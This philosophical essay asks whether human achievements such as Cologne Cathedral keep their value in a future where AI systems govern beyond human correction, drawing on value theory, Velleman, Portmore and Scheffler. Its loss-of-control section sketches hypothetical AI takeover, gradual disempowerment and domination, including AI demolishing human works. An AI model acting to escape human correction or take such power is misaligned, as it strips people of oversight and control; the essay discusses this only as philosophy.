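# Whether human achievements keep their value in a future run by AI systems that humans do not control

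## The question and the kinds of value it involves

Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, and their successors finished it in 1880. Most of the people who cut stone for it, or paid for it, died without seeing the towers. Suppose that AI systems one day decide everything on Earth and no human can overrule them. They might quarry the cathedral for its stone, keep it in perfect repair in an empty city, or run Cologne so well that its people have more time than ever to sit in the nave. In which of these futures, if any, would the masons' work lose value?

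The same question arises for vaccines, symphonies, proofs and political struggles, and for what people endured in the hope that something would come of it. The dispute is about what past deeds are worth, not whether they happened, since no later ruler can make it false that the masons laid those stones. Some philosophers hold that a deed has all the value it will ever have as soon as someone has done it. Others hold that its value depends on what follows, on who takes the work up, or on who holds power afterwards. Part of the disagreement arises because the word "value" covers several things, only some of which later events can change. An achievement is a difficult result that someone brings about through their own competence, so raising a stone vault forty metres high counts as one but winning a lottery does not.

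### Intrinsic, final and instrumental value

In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (2012) argues that philosophers long treated two distinctions as one when they contrasted things good in themselves with things good as means. The first distinction is between ends and means. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. The second concerns the source of a thing's value. Intrinsic value depends only on the thing's internal nature, while extrinsic value depends on its relations to other things. If the two distinctions are separate, something can be valuable for its own sake because of its history.

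The early twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore tested for intrinsic value by asking which things people would judge to be good if those things existed in absolute isolation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains. He also held that two things exactly alike must have the same intrinsic value. On this view, a stone-for-stone copy of the cathedral in a desert would have the same intrinsic value as the original. If the original still matters more because medieval masons built it and centuries of worshippers knelt in it, that extra value is not intrinsic, but it is not necessarily usefulness either.

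Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, makes the point with the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, his wartime order freeing slaves in the rebel states. The pen did its useful work long ago. Yet Kagan suggests that the world is richer for its existence and that destroying it would be a loss in its own right. Without its history, he adds, the pen would probably have no such value at all. (Kagan keeps the word "intrinsic" for this; in Korsgaard's vocabulary it is final value that is not intrinsic.)

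Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's best-known example in *A Distinction in Value* (1999) is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means for admirers to feel connected to her. They reply that this may explain how the admirers came to care about the dress, but that people who idolise Diana do not value it merely as useful for some purpose. Their other example, a wilderness, is harder to explain as a means. It may be valuable because no human has touched it, which is a fact about its relations to something else, and it would keep that value even if nobody could ever visit. Korsgaard's examples are handsome china and enamelled frying pans, which people choose partly for their own sake, but only because such things have a use in human life. Without cooks, a pan of that kind would lose its final value along with its usefulness.

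Tucker disputes these examples in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. He points out that Diana's dress would have had a different value if she had been a villain, so its value derives from her life, and he argues that derived value cannot be final. On his view, the pen and the dress have sentimental value, a power to stir the feelings of particular people. If an AI melted down Lincoln's pen in a world without people, Kagan could say that the world had lost something valuable, whereas on Tucker's account the pen's special value would already have disappeared with the last person who cared about Lincoln. But Tucker agrees with his opponents that sentimental value is not instrumental, so both sides accept that something can lack intrinsic value without being merely useful. He also concedes that it is unclear how his argument would apply to an untouched forest.

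Tucker's argument also applies less well to deeds than to souvenirs. A souvenir is valuable because of something somebody did, whereas the difficulty and skill are part of the deed itself. The masons' labour is not part of the stones of Cologne's cathedral, but it is part of the building of the cathedral, an event that took centuries. Much therefore depends on what we count as part of the thing being valued. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss philosophers who would say that the bearer of value is never the wilderness but always the fact that an untouched wilderness exists. On that view, the wilderness's relation to things outside it becomes part of what has value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards, since the fact is worth having only because the wilderness is. Still, anyone thinking about the future can choose in the same way what to include in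 the thing being valued. What AI systems do later is part of the cathedral's whole history, but not of one mason's working life.

### Organic unity

Moore had a principle for the relation between such a whole and its parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he applies the word "organic" to a whole whose intrinsic value differs in amount from the sum of the values of its parts. An organic unity, in other words, is a whole of which simple addition gives the wrong value. His example is a person's consciousness of a beautiful object. The object with nobody aware of it has comparatively little value, and mere awareness, which is also present when someone stares at a blank wall, may have very little either. Together they make something of great value. With invented numbers: let the object be worth 1 and the awareness 1, and let the experience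 of the object be worth 20. The missing 18 belongs to neither part. In symbols,

V(whole) = V(part 1) + V(part 2) + h,

where h is the value that the whole has as a whole. It can be negative, as when two bad things combine into something much worse than either would suggest.

Moore distinguishes parts from means. The train that carried a visitor to the gallery was a means to the experience. The same experience could conceivably exist without any train, but not without the painting, because the painting is part of the thing that is good. Moore also insists that a part has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it. For him, saying that something has value only "as a part" means that it has no value of its own.

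Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, introduces the idea through the days of a life. On the simplest theory, the value of a life is the sum of the values of its days. Under Moore's principle, we should not assume this. J. David Velleman makes a related argument that two lives with the same gains and losses can differ in worth.

Moore claims that parts never change in value. Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, contrasts this with a view he finds in Korsgaard, on which a part can gain or lose value when it enters a whole, so no extra term is needed for the value of the whole as a whole. Suppose the raising of the cathedral is worth 10, and AI systems later demolish it out of indifference. Moore can say that the achievement is still worth 10 and that the history containing both events has a value of −4 as a whole. On the other view, the achievement itself has dropped to 6. The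 total is 6 either way, and Hurka shows that the two methods can always give the same total, though they differ on whether the achievement kept its value. Someone who says "what the masons did is worth as much as ever, but it is now part of a sad story" and someone who says "their work has come to less" may therefore rank possible futures identically. Hurka thinks that one method can still express a particular judgement better than the other, and posthumous achievement is among the topics on which he compares them. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further than either view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a thing's value can vary so much with its context that it turns from good to bad.

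### Four ways a later event can matter

A later event can end an achievement's effects. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and people have benefited ever since. If AI systems released the virus and let vaccine production lapse, those benefits would stop growing. People in the future would lose the vaccine's instrumental value, but this would not undo the benefit to people whose lives it had already saved.

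Later events can also change the value of the whole to which an achievement belongs. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets, and after his death Johannes Kepler used those records to work out the laws of planetary motion. Someone who thinks only about usefulness will count the laws as a second good that the records helped to bring about. Someone who believes in organic unities may also see value in how the two efforts fit together. If a fire had destroyed the records before Kepler could use them, Brahe's observations would have been just as careful, but they would have been part of a whole in which decades of work were wasted.

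More controversially, a later event might change the achievement's own final value. The clearest example is the philosopher Monroe Beardsley's rare stamp. If the post office prints a few hundred million more copies, the stamp loses value although its paper and ink have not changed. Beardsley took this as a sign that the stamp was never valuable for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that he assumed final value must rest on internal features, which is the point in dispute. If they are right, an AI that built ten thousand cathedrals as fine as Cologne's could lower the original's final value without altering the building, at least so far as that value rested on rarity. The value that rests on who built it would remain, because later copies cannot change who built it.

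Finally, a later event may end people's appreciation of the achievement. For example, a shelf of poems may survive after the last reader of their language dies. On Moore's account this is a great loss, because the value lay more in the experience of the poems than in the poems themselves. But only future experience is lost, and the readings that people have already enjoyed stay as good as they were.

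This leaves open whether the dead can be worse off. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, has the impression that most people, when asked, say that events after a person's death cannot harm or benefit that person. Someone who agrees can still think that the person's work has lost value, because the value of a cathedral is different from the welfare of its masons.

### Loss of control and three AI futures

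Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that shape events. This is close to the usual sense in recent work, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys. Somani and colleagues (2025) describe situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with consequences that may be catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues (2026) write of systems that operate outside human control. Stix and colleagues (2025) sort the possibilities by severity and persistence. Persistence matters here because if people regained control after a bad decade, later generations could restore and resume much of what came before.

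Chin and colleagues complain that most such accounts never explain what control is. They propose defining it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody at some level, so one group can keep it while another loses it. On this definition, people can lose control of an AI system without losing control of what they care about, and the reverse is also possible. Humans might fail to constrain an AI and still have a reliable food supply, or they might lose control of the food supply through disruption that leaves no AI in charge of anything. People who receive every good thing without setting any goals of their own are not in control, however content they may be.

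Humans could lose control without AI systems suddenly seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual disempowerment in which people lose influence over economies, cultures and states. Adam Bales (2024), whose work Chin and colleagues also summarise, distinguishes domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over humans, from incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want. He separates both from disenfranchisement, where AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future, though people could still live comfortably.

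Three different futures fit the definition of lost control. In the first, AI systems are indifferent to human works, and may demolish Cologne Cathedral to build data centres or let it decay. In the second, AI systems carry on human works. They maintain the cathedral, extend human mathematics and perhaps compose in the tradition of Bach, whether or not humans are alive to hear it. In the third, AI systems rule humans well. People live long and interesting lives, visit the cathedral and teach their children who built it, but they cannot remove their rulers. The second and third futures can overlap, since a good ruler may also preserve human works. The three futures threaten achievements in very different ways. Indifference can end both the effects of achievements and people's appreciation of them. Under benevolent rule both may flourish, so anyone who thinks that something has still gone wrong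 must identify a problem other than the destruction of human works.

### Authorship and governance

Part of the explanation may be that making things is different from being in charge of them. Authorship means producing a work or a course of events through one's own thought and choices, while governance means having the power to decide what happens next, including what happens to past works. The masons who built the choir of Cologne's cathedral shared in its authorship, but they never governed the city. When work on the cathedral resumed in 1842, after a pause of roughly three centuries, Cologne belonged to Prussia, a state that had not existed when the first masons began, but this change of rulers did not transfer authorship of the medieval choir to the Prussians.

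Every generation gives up control of its works when it dies, but under AI rule, for the first time, no later humans would take over that control. This would not change the authorship of past works, which is a matter of who made them. Human authorship of future works is less secure, and it can shrink even where humans still govern. A parliament could keep the power to switch off every machine in the country and still leave all the composing and theorem-proving to machines. Humans can also create without governing, as people without any political power have done in writing great poems.

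An AI takeover might change four things together: who is left, whether they are conscious, whether they remember what humans did, and who governs. Someone who feels that the whole scenario makes a cathedral pointless cannot tell from that reaction alone which change is responsible. They may be reacting to extinction, which an asteroid could also cause. Samuel Scheffler conjectures that much of what people do now would lose its point for them if humanity were to end soon after their own deaths. In other cases, only some of the four things change. A defeated people may survive and remember everything while strangers decide its future, and a machine that is not conscious could preserve every record while nobody is left to appreciate any of them. Comparing such cases, imagined and real, is a way to find out which of the four changes is responsible.

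## Two lives with the same gains and losses: can later events change what earlier efforts were worth?

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two versions of a life in which ten quarrelsome years of marriage are followed by many contented ones. In one, the couple learn from their quarrels and the marriage becomes happy. In the other, they divorce, and the person soon remarries happily. Velleman asks readers to suppose that the person is equally well off at every moment in both versions. He still thinks the life with one marriage is better, because its bad years become the foundation of later happiness instead of being wasted.

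This case is about welfare, not the worth of anyone's work. But if later events can change what ten years of effort contribute to a life, they might also change what a mason's effort contributes to the history of a cathedral.

### Why the same moments might make a better life

Velleman argues against the idea that a life is worth the sum of its moments. He compares a life that climbs from a deprived childhood to a peaceful retirement with one that slides from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age, and stipulates that the good and bad times match exactly. He thinks most people would call the climbing life better. If only the sum counted, every happy year of childhood would count toward a good life no matter what came later, and we do not read the opening chapters of a biography that way.

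Timing alone does not explain the preference. Velleman suspects that a politician would not care whether his ten years of success came in his thirties or his fifties, if that were the only difference. He would care much more whether they came at the end of a slow rise or just before a collapse. He would also care whether his years of toil ended with an election victory or with a lottery win that let him retire early. The victory would make the toil a good investment, while the lottery win would make it unnecessary.

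People also want to learn from their misfortunes. If only the sum of gains and losses counted, someone who had suffered a tragedy could just as well learn the same lesson from a book. The tragedy's instrumental value as a means to the lesson does not explain this desire, because we do not add the value of a means to the value of its end. If we did, we would do best to pursue every goal by the longest route. Velleman concludes that the lesson redeems the tragedy by changing what it means in the story of the life, whereas an unrelated benefit would only offset it.

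To answer the objection that the life with one marriage seems better only because the person got what they originally wanted, Velleman adds a second, equally strong wish to start afresh with someone else. Each ending then fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the ending in which the effort paid off. *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (Portmore 2007) gives a cleaner pair of cases. Hal and Ian each struggle through ten miserable years in a first marriage, then divorce, remarry and spend ten happy years with their second wives. Hal's second marriage succeeds largely because of what he learned in the first, while Ian learned nothing useful from his. Portmore thinks Hal's life went better.

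Some philosophers distrust these reactions. Fred Feldman suggests that people who imagine a life of improvement unknowingly add the pleasure of noticing the improvement, or admire the life as they would a well-made story. Kraut (2018), in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, holds that narrative factors count only when they affect our experience. On his view, Hal has no advantage over Ian unless Hal feels it, and nothing that happens after a person dies can make their life better or worse.

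### Where the extra value goes

Suppose a teacher spends ten hard years trying to found a school and then has twenty good years. Say, with invented numbers, that the struggle is worth −5 and the good years +8. If she gives up on the school and her later happiness comes from an unrelated job, her life is worth 3. If she spends the good years running the school she struggled to found, say her life is worth 7. The dispute is about where the extra 4 belongs.

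One answer is that the extra value belongs to the life as a whole, as in Moore's account of organic unities, and the struggle's own value stays at −5. The other is that the struggle's own value rises from −5 to −1 because it led to the school's success.

Now suppose that a fire destroys the school soon after she retires, and nobody rebuilds it. Her twenty good years still count for +8 because they have already happened. Whether the extra 4 remains depends on why it was added. If her struggle only had to lead to a success, the 4 remains, since the school did open and teach children for twenty years. If the success also had to last, the 4 is lost. If the fire instead came the night before the school opened, there would be no good years to count.

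| What happens | Extra value belongs to the whole life | Struggle itself changes in value |
|---|---|---|
| Good years have nothing to do with the struggle | −5 + 8 = 3 | −5 + 8 = 3 |
| Good years grow out of the struggle | −5 + 8 + 4 = 7 | −1 + 8 = 7 |
| School burns after twenty years, and success had to last | −5 + 8 + 0 = 3 | −5 + 8 = 3 |
| School burns before it opens | −5 + 0 + 0 = −5 | −5 + 0 = −5 |

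The two answers give the same total in every row, as Hurka showed they always can, but they disagree about what the late fire did. If the extra value belonged to the whole life, the fire made that life worse as a whole but left the value of the ten hard years unchanged. If it belonged to the struggle, the fire made those years worse two decades after they had ended. Velleman finds this incredible, since he thinks how a person was faring from day to day is "beyond alteration". We might say that a happy adulthood made up for a hard youth, but not that it made the youth less hard.

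Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, instead gives parts of a life different weights, as teachers do with exams in a final grade. The struggle keeps its value of −5 but counts only a fifth as much, so it contributes −1 to the value of the whole life. Liu also allows for the reverse, which she calls corruption. A friend's betrayal doesn't change how pleasant the years of friendship were, but those years may count for less in your life than if the friendship had faded.

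### Which sacrifices pay off

Portmore defends the Not-for-Naught View, on which it is better for people, other things being equal, if the sacrifices they made for some end were not in vain. The view covers only sacrifices that people chose. If a dog bites a lonely man and he meets the love of his life in the emergency room, the bite needed no redeeming, because he did not suffer it for the sake of anything. Portmore also holds that success can at most cancel the loss from a sacrifice, so the extra value in the teacher's case could be 4 or 5 but not 6. Without that limit, people would have reason to make sacrifices just to redeem them later.

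Portmore argues that whether a sacrifice is redeemed depends on what the person was trying to do. In his example, Dr Smith gives up family life and professional recognition to work in secret on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds one, but has a heart attack before she can publish it. An activist opposed to her use of fetal stem cells destroys her only records, and she dies without having told anyone. Portmore counts her sacrifices as unredeemed because her goal was to cure people, and she would not have made them for the discovery alone. He contrasts her with prisoners of war who build a bridge for their captors, only for their own side to blow it up. If they built it to feel like human beings again, they lose nothing when it is destroyed.

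This makes it hard to generalize about how AI systems could affect the works of the past. If they deleted the world's medical records, they could do to thousands of researchers what the activist did to Dr Smith. Demolishing a cathedral might frustrate the hopes of a mason who wanted people to pray there forever, but not those of a mason who worked mainly to feed his children.

It is also unclear how a later good must be connected to an earlier effort to redeem it. Liu argues that the effort must do more than cause the good. In one of her examples, a struggling songwriter called Ayumi moves to Los Angeles, takes a job in a coffee shop to pay the rent, and meets a customer there with whom she has a happy relationship. Her sacrifice for music led to the meeting, but music plays no part in the relationship, and Liu denies that the relationship redeems the sacrifice. If Ayumi became a music teacher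 instead, she would use the skills she had sacrificed so much to gain, and this would redeem her sacrifice to a decent degree even though she never succeeded as a songwriter. By the same standard, an AI that crushed Cologne Cathedral for road stone would get some benefit from the masons' labour without redeeming it.

### Whether the effort itself can gain or lose value

Velleman's claim that past well-being never changes has critics among philosophers who otherwise agree with him. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, repeats an objection of Jeff McMahan's. Velleman lets later events change the value of a long stretch of life, and a moment is only a very short stretch, so he owes an explanation of why moments should be immune. Kauppinen's own view is that they are not. He measures what an event adds to someone's life story by multiplying three things:

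value of the event = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × how far the person deserves success.

He concedes that nobody has a procedure for putting numbers into this formula. But its first term depends on what happens later, so the event's value does too.

Kauppinen's most vivid case is Martin Luther Bling, whose life matches Martin Luther King's until 1966. Bling then sells his name to advertisers and opens a civil rights theme park with segregated facilities, which does much to undo what the movement had achieved. He enjoys his last three years more than King enjoyed his. Kauppinen thinks Bling's life was still worse for him than King's was for King, because Bling destroyed the worth of his own earlier work. The example may be persuasive partly because Bling wrongs other people, so it is debatable evidence about what was good for Bling himself. It is easier to accept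 that his early marches amounted to less than King's did.

Ben Bradley rejects this kind of change. He holds that the intrinsic value of anything depends only on its intrinsic properties, so the worth of the teacher's ten years depends only on those years. Kauppinen replies that the basic features that make a time good could include its relations to other times. Bradley's principle, like Moore's, is also about intrinsic value. Someone who thinks Lincoln's pen is valuable for its own sake because of its history can accept the principle and still deny that it settles how valuable the ten years were for their own sake.

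Bradley's other objection, in *Narrativity, Freedom, and Redeeming the Past* (2011), is about choice. Suppose a man has worked for twenty years to make a difficult marriage happy, and could now leave it for a slightly happier future with someone else. Staying would make those twenty years worthwhile. Bradley asks why prudence should require him to care about that as well as his future. If it does, what is prudent can change merely because time has passed. A man who foresaw all this at the start should plan to stay, because at that point his future is his whole life. Twenty years later he should leave, although nothing has surprised him. Kauppinen accepts this result, arguing that what lies in the past and what lies in the future have changed. Portmore faces a related worry about sunk costs. If it can be rational to finish a project so that past sacrifices will not have been in vain, a government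 can use the same reasoning to keep fighting a war because so many soldiers have already died in it.

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, defend the simple sum by assigning the extra value to the later success. In their view, hard work can make a later success better, but not the reverse. The teacher's good years at the school would be worth 12 instead of 8, and −5 + 12 is again 7. This method treats the late fire differently from the others. The years after the fire may be worse, but no later event can reduce the 12, because it belongs to years that are already over.

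Hersch and Weltman value effort itself by what a person could reasonably expect it to achieve at the time. They point out that nobody should fire an investment banker for a sound investment that fails through bad luck. They apply this to Dale Dorsey's example of a physicist, Albert, who dies a year before finishing his life's research, which his student Joan then completes for his sake. Albert had trained Joan and built the tools she needed, so he had good reason to expect the work would be finished. If a fluke had stopped her, Albert's life would have been no worse, though the world might have been. On this view, AI systems that discard human research in the next century would not harm researchers who had died by then, but a well-founded expectation that they will discard it could make researchers worse off today.

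Part of the disagreement may arise because "well-being at a time" covers several things. Moreno (2025) argues, in a debate about people's changing attitudes, that it is not one unified concept. Hauskeller (2016), discussing other work of Kauppinen's, suggests that Che Guevara would have lived longer and perhaps more happily if he had fought less passionately against poverty, but that his life would have been less meaningful. No later event can change how much the quarrels hurt, and Velleman's remarks about a hard youth are persuasive because they bring suffering to mind. It is much less odd to say that the outcome decided whether the quarrels had a point. McElroy's (2011) *On redemption, the value of putting bad things to good use* holds that redemption makes a bad past more meaningful, and treats meaning as a value distinct from happiness.

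### How the future can matter without causing the past

None of this requires backward causation. As Portmore says, rain today makes yesterday's forecast true without affecting yesterday. In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto studied what he called narrative sentences, which describe one event by referring to a later one. His best-known example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who records everything as it happens, including people's thoughts. Even this chronicler could not have written that sentence in 1618. The peace of 1648 made a new description of people's actions in 1618 true without changing those actions. Likewise, when Cologne Cathedral was finished, it became true that the archbishop who laid its foundation stone had started a building that would take 632 years.

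Many descriptions that depend on later events also express a judgement of value. We call an experiment "pioneering" if others followed it, and a sacrifice "futile" if nothing came of it. Danto's point about language shows that such judgements need not imply that later events cause changes in the past, though it does not prove that they reflect a real change in value.

George Pitcher used a similar idea in 1984 to explain how events after a person's death could harm that person. He thought that later events can harm the living person, though not the corpse. If the world blew up during the term of Ronald Reagan's successor, Reagan would already have been the second-to-last president while he was in office. Joel Feinberg adopted this account. He describes a woman who gives thirty years to an institution that she founded. In one version it collapses shortly before her death, but her friends hide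 the news and she dies contented. In the other it collapses just after she has died. She never learns of the collapse in either version, so Feinberg could not see why its timing should affect whether she was harmed. On this account, she was in a harmed condition from the time she first staked her hopes on the institution, and its collapse only revealed this. Kauppinen draws the corresponding conclusion that if others reach your goal after your death, you were better off while you worked for it, because you were not wasting your time.

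If later events can harm someone retroactively, it is hard to say when the harm occurs. Velleman grants that such harm would be possible if well-being were a relation between present desires and what later fulfils them, just as a later event can make a liar of someone. But then people who died in the middle of ambitious projects would have fared worse and worse towards the end, because they kept acquiring ambitions that would go unfulfilled. Hersch and Weltman report a further objection from Bradley. If someone will eventually get what he wants, this is true at every earlier time, so it seems arbitrary to say he benefits at the time he wants it. One way out is to stop assigning the harm to a particular time. The collapse of the institution could make the founder's life as a whole less successful without making any particular day in it worse.

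### Whether a fixed fact has a fixed value

Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz, took comfort in the thought that nothing and nobody can take away a person's past. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946) he compares the past to a full granary, which stores what people have done, whom they have loved and what they have bravely suffered. He thought old people therefore had no reason to envy the young for their possibilities, because the old already have realities in their past.

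Frankl is right about the facts, but a conclusion about their value requires a further step. On 6 May 1954, Roger Bannister ran a mile in 3 minutes 59.4 seconds. No later runner can change that time, or the fact that he was the first person on record to run a mile in under four minutes. His time stood as the record for only 46 days, until John Landy beat it. If the run was valuable for the running itself, or for being the first of its kind, that value was secure by the end of the race. Any value it had as the fastest mile depended on what other runners did later.

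So an unchangeable fact about the past has a fixed value only if that value does not depend on later events. Bradley's principle about intrinsic value would supply this premise, but Frankl's image of the granary does not. The premise is plausible for courage and love, which matter for what they are at the time. It is much less plausible for Dr Smith's years in the laboratory, because she sacrificed them for patients she never managed to treat.

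A value could be fixed from the start and still depend on later events. Portmore notes that if the future is already settled, later events don't change the value of a sacrifice. A sacrifice that was always going to succeed was less bad from the start. On that assumption, and if the extra value can belong to the struggle itself, the teacher's ten hard years were already worth either −1 or −5 on the day they ended. Nobody could have known which at the time, because it depended on whether the school would burn.

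## Humanity ends soon after our deaths: Scheffler's doomsday and infertility cases

When the teacher's school burned down, there were still children to teach and adults who could have built another. In *The Afterlife*, a set of lectures he gave at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) considers cases in which nobody comes after us. He asks how much of what people do now depends on the collective afterlife, his name for the continued life of humanity after one's own death. He later published the lectures as *Death and the Afterlife*, with comments by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and others. In both of his main cases, humans govern themselves until the end, so a change of rulers cannot explain any loss of value.

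### What each case isolates

In the doomsday case, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to this, and he infers that people care about things other than their own experiences. But the case combines several losses. Everyone you love who outlives you will die violently and too soon, and the asteroid will destroy every book, building and forest.

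Scheffler takes the infertility case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Unlike in the doomsday case, everyone now alive can live to old age, but no new people will follow them. If this prospect still horrifies us, the reason cannot be that our loved ones will die young. The rest of the world also survives, including buildings such as Cologne Cathedral, though nobody will be left to use them. Altshuler points out in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* (2017) that saving the African rhino would be pointless before the asteroid but might become more urgent in an infertile world, because the rhinos would outlive us.

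James imagines people in this world sinking into apathy. They lose interest even in sex, and her narrator, an Oxford don, rarely gets any pleasure from his books, music and wine. Scheffler says a novelist's guess has no special authority, but he finds the general picture plausible. He considers a selfish explanation, that the youngest people would dread growing old with nobody to feed or nurse them. But even if robots would look after them comfortably, he finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths.

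Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, offers another explanation. We may be distressed because we sympathise with the last generation, who will watch their projects fail and their friends die. Our horror would then show that we care about other people's experiences, but not that we care about anything else. The robots would make the last generation comfortable but would not remove all of its grief.

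### Three claims about losing heart

In his afterlife conjecture, Scheffler predicts that people in an infertile world would lose confidence that many kinds of activity were worthwhile, stop seeing reasons to take part in many familiar pursuits, and lose their emotional investment in them. The prediction does not cover all activities.

Scheffler distinguishes the prediction that people would lose heart from the claims that they would be right to and that their work would really be worth less. He names a thesis for each and limits all three to many of the things we care about, exempting some, such as relief from severe pain. The attitudinal dependency thesis holds that these things matter to us only because we are confident that humanity will continue. The justificatory thesis holds that we have good reason to let them matter to us only if humanity does in fact continue. The evaluative thesis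 holds that they would have less value, or none, if humanity did not continue.

Scheffler defends the attitudinal thesis but argues for the other two only indirectly. He imagines an all-powerful being offering the infertile world a choice between restoring humanity's future and a drug that makes everyone falsely believe in that future. Either would cheer people up, but hardly anyone would think the drug just as good. Scheffler concludes that we already assume our projects need a real future, not just a belief in one.

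This assumption could be false, and Scheffler leaves open the possibility that people who lost heart would be making a mistake. He thinks it implausible that cancer researchers would be mistaken to give up. He is less certain about a historian who abandons a planned study of Bulgarian military history. The historian may be wrong to give up, or he may have discovered that his work was always worth doing partly because it belonged to a human history that would continue.

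Whether past achievements would lose their worth depends on the evaluative thesis, because people could become too miserable to care about a cathedral without it losing any value. Even the evaluative thesis may not show that past achievements would lose their worth, since Scheffler's examples are nearly all things that people are still doing or planning to do. A surgeon in an infertile world might see little point in training students, but she would have no reason to think the patients she had already cured were any less worth curing.

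### Which projects need a future

Cancer research is vulnerable to humanity's early end for two reasons. A cure may be generations away, and most of its value would lie in helping large numbers of people over a long time. Even a cure discovered tomorrow would do far less good if the last patient were already alive. The same is true of much political reform and most work on earthquake safety. People would understandably abandon a goal they could no longer reach. Scheffler is more struck that the certainty of their own deaths doesn't stop people from working willingly toward goals that nobody will reach in their lifetimes.

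Traditions need successors in another way, since part of the point of keeping up a tradition is to hand it on. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, cites rabbinical study, stamp collecting and Cajun cooking. People may take up a hobby just for fun, but those who stick with it usually come to want others to continue it. Scheffler thinks that valuing something nearly always involves wanting it to last. The last cooks in Louisiana could still make an excellent gumbo and enjoy it together, but they would have no one to pass the cuisine on to.

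It is harder to say whether a poem would lose its value. Frankfurt argues that making a fine painting or string quartet could satisfy an artist enormously even if nobody would be left to admire it. He thinks the same about anything people value for its own sake. Wolf also expects many intellectual and artistic pursuits to keep their value, and suggests that personal relationships might come to matter more.

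Altshuler answers that someone can believe that philosophy is valuable and still see no point in writing any more of it. He imagines Frankfurt stranded with a quill and a scroll on an island that the sea will cover shortly after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would spend his time writing a reply to Scheffler. But the island also deprives Frankfurt of living readers, as Altshuler acknowledges, whereas a poet in an infertile world could still read her work to her friends.

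Timmerman gives a better-controlled example in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018). Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the guests may not photograph it or discuss it with anyone who wasn't there. While she is carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see her sculpture and enjoy it as much as she had expected. Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to conclude that her work had become less worthwhile, though he admits that reasonable people disagree. His example is convincing for work made for a particular audience, but a poet writing for readers a century from now would lose her audience.

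Of the things we value, pleasures seem to depend least on humanity's future. Scheffler suspects that even a good meal might be less rewarding if people knew that humanity was about to end, because we understand such pleasures as parts of a good life and might no longer know what a good life was. Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in the Boston Review in 2014, holds that the joy of eating, dancing or talking with friends is a proper response to those activities, whatever happens later. Someone too depressed to enjoy a meal has lost something, but that does not mean enjoying meals has become pointless.

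Buying a hotel in Monopoly matters to the players only within the game, so news of human extinction could not make it more pointless. But Scheffler notes that people may enjoy games as a rest from things that really matter, and games might feel less like a rest if little else mattered any more.

Timmerman adds that most people spend their time mainly on things that affect people already alive, and could replace many of the projects they lost. A cancer researcher, for example, could work on pain relief for existing patients. Timmerman concludes that the end of humanity need not make most people's lives worse overall, though it could still be right to lament it.

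### Players in a world about to vanish

*I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) studied a small imitation of Scheffler's thought experiment, which nobody can run for real. The title reverses a saying often attributed to Martin Luther, that he would plant his apple tree even if he knew the world would go to pieces tomorrow. The study used logs from a trial version of ArcheAge, a Korean online fantasy game in which players fight, farm, trade and build houses. The trial ran for about eleven weeks, from December 2011 to February 2012, and then the company deleted every character and all their property. The logs contain about 275 million records of what 81,174 players did.

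The researchers selected the 22,945 players who had logged in on at least five days. They compared each player's last day of play with the days before it, and counted an action as unusual if its frequency was more than two standard deviations from that player's average. About 41 per cent did something unusual on their last day. Of these, 3,150 stayed until the game world ended and 6,242 had quit earlier.

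Players who stayed until the end largely stopped improving their characters. They gained fewer levels, completed fewer quests and changed their abilities less often. But they sent more messages, formed more groups and exchanged more items. Chat in the players' guilds became slightly more cheerful over the eleven weeks. Society in the game did not collapse. In the last two weeks, only 334 players killed a character of their own race, which the game treats as murder, although such killings became more common relative to permitted combat.

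The comparison with early quitters weakens the support this seems to give Scheffler. Players gave up work that would have benefited them later, but early quitters also stopped levelling up and completing quests on their last day, although the game continued for everyone else. Players may therefore have stopped because their own time in the game was ending, whether or not the world was ending with it. Scheffler, however, asks about people whose own lives run their full course.

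The two groups differed most clearly in violence. Killing other players ranked sixth among the actions that quitters took unusually often on their last day, but only 48th for those who stayed. Facing the end together may have made people kinder, which would fit Wolf's suggestion about relationships, but it is at least as likely that those who stayed had already liked the game and its players more.

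The researchers point out that no humans died and that players may have been used to such endings, because there had been three earlier trials. The players also had somewhere else to go. Levelling up is mainly a means to later play, so the results are weak evidence about activities that people value for their own sake. Nobody could tell from the logs whether any player came to think that a house they had built in January had not been worth building.

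### Why the future matters to people who will not see it

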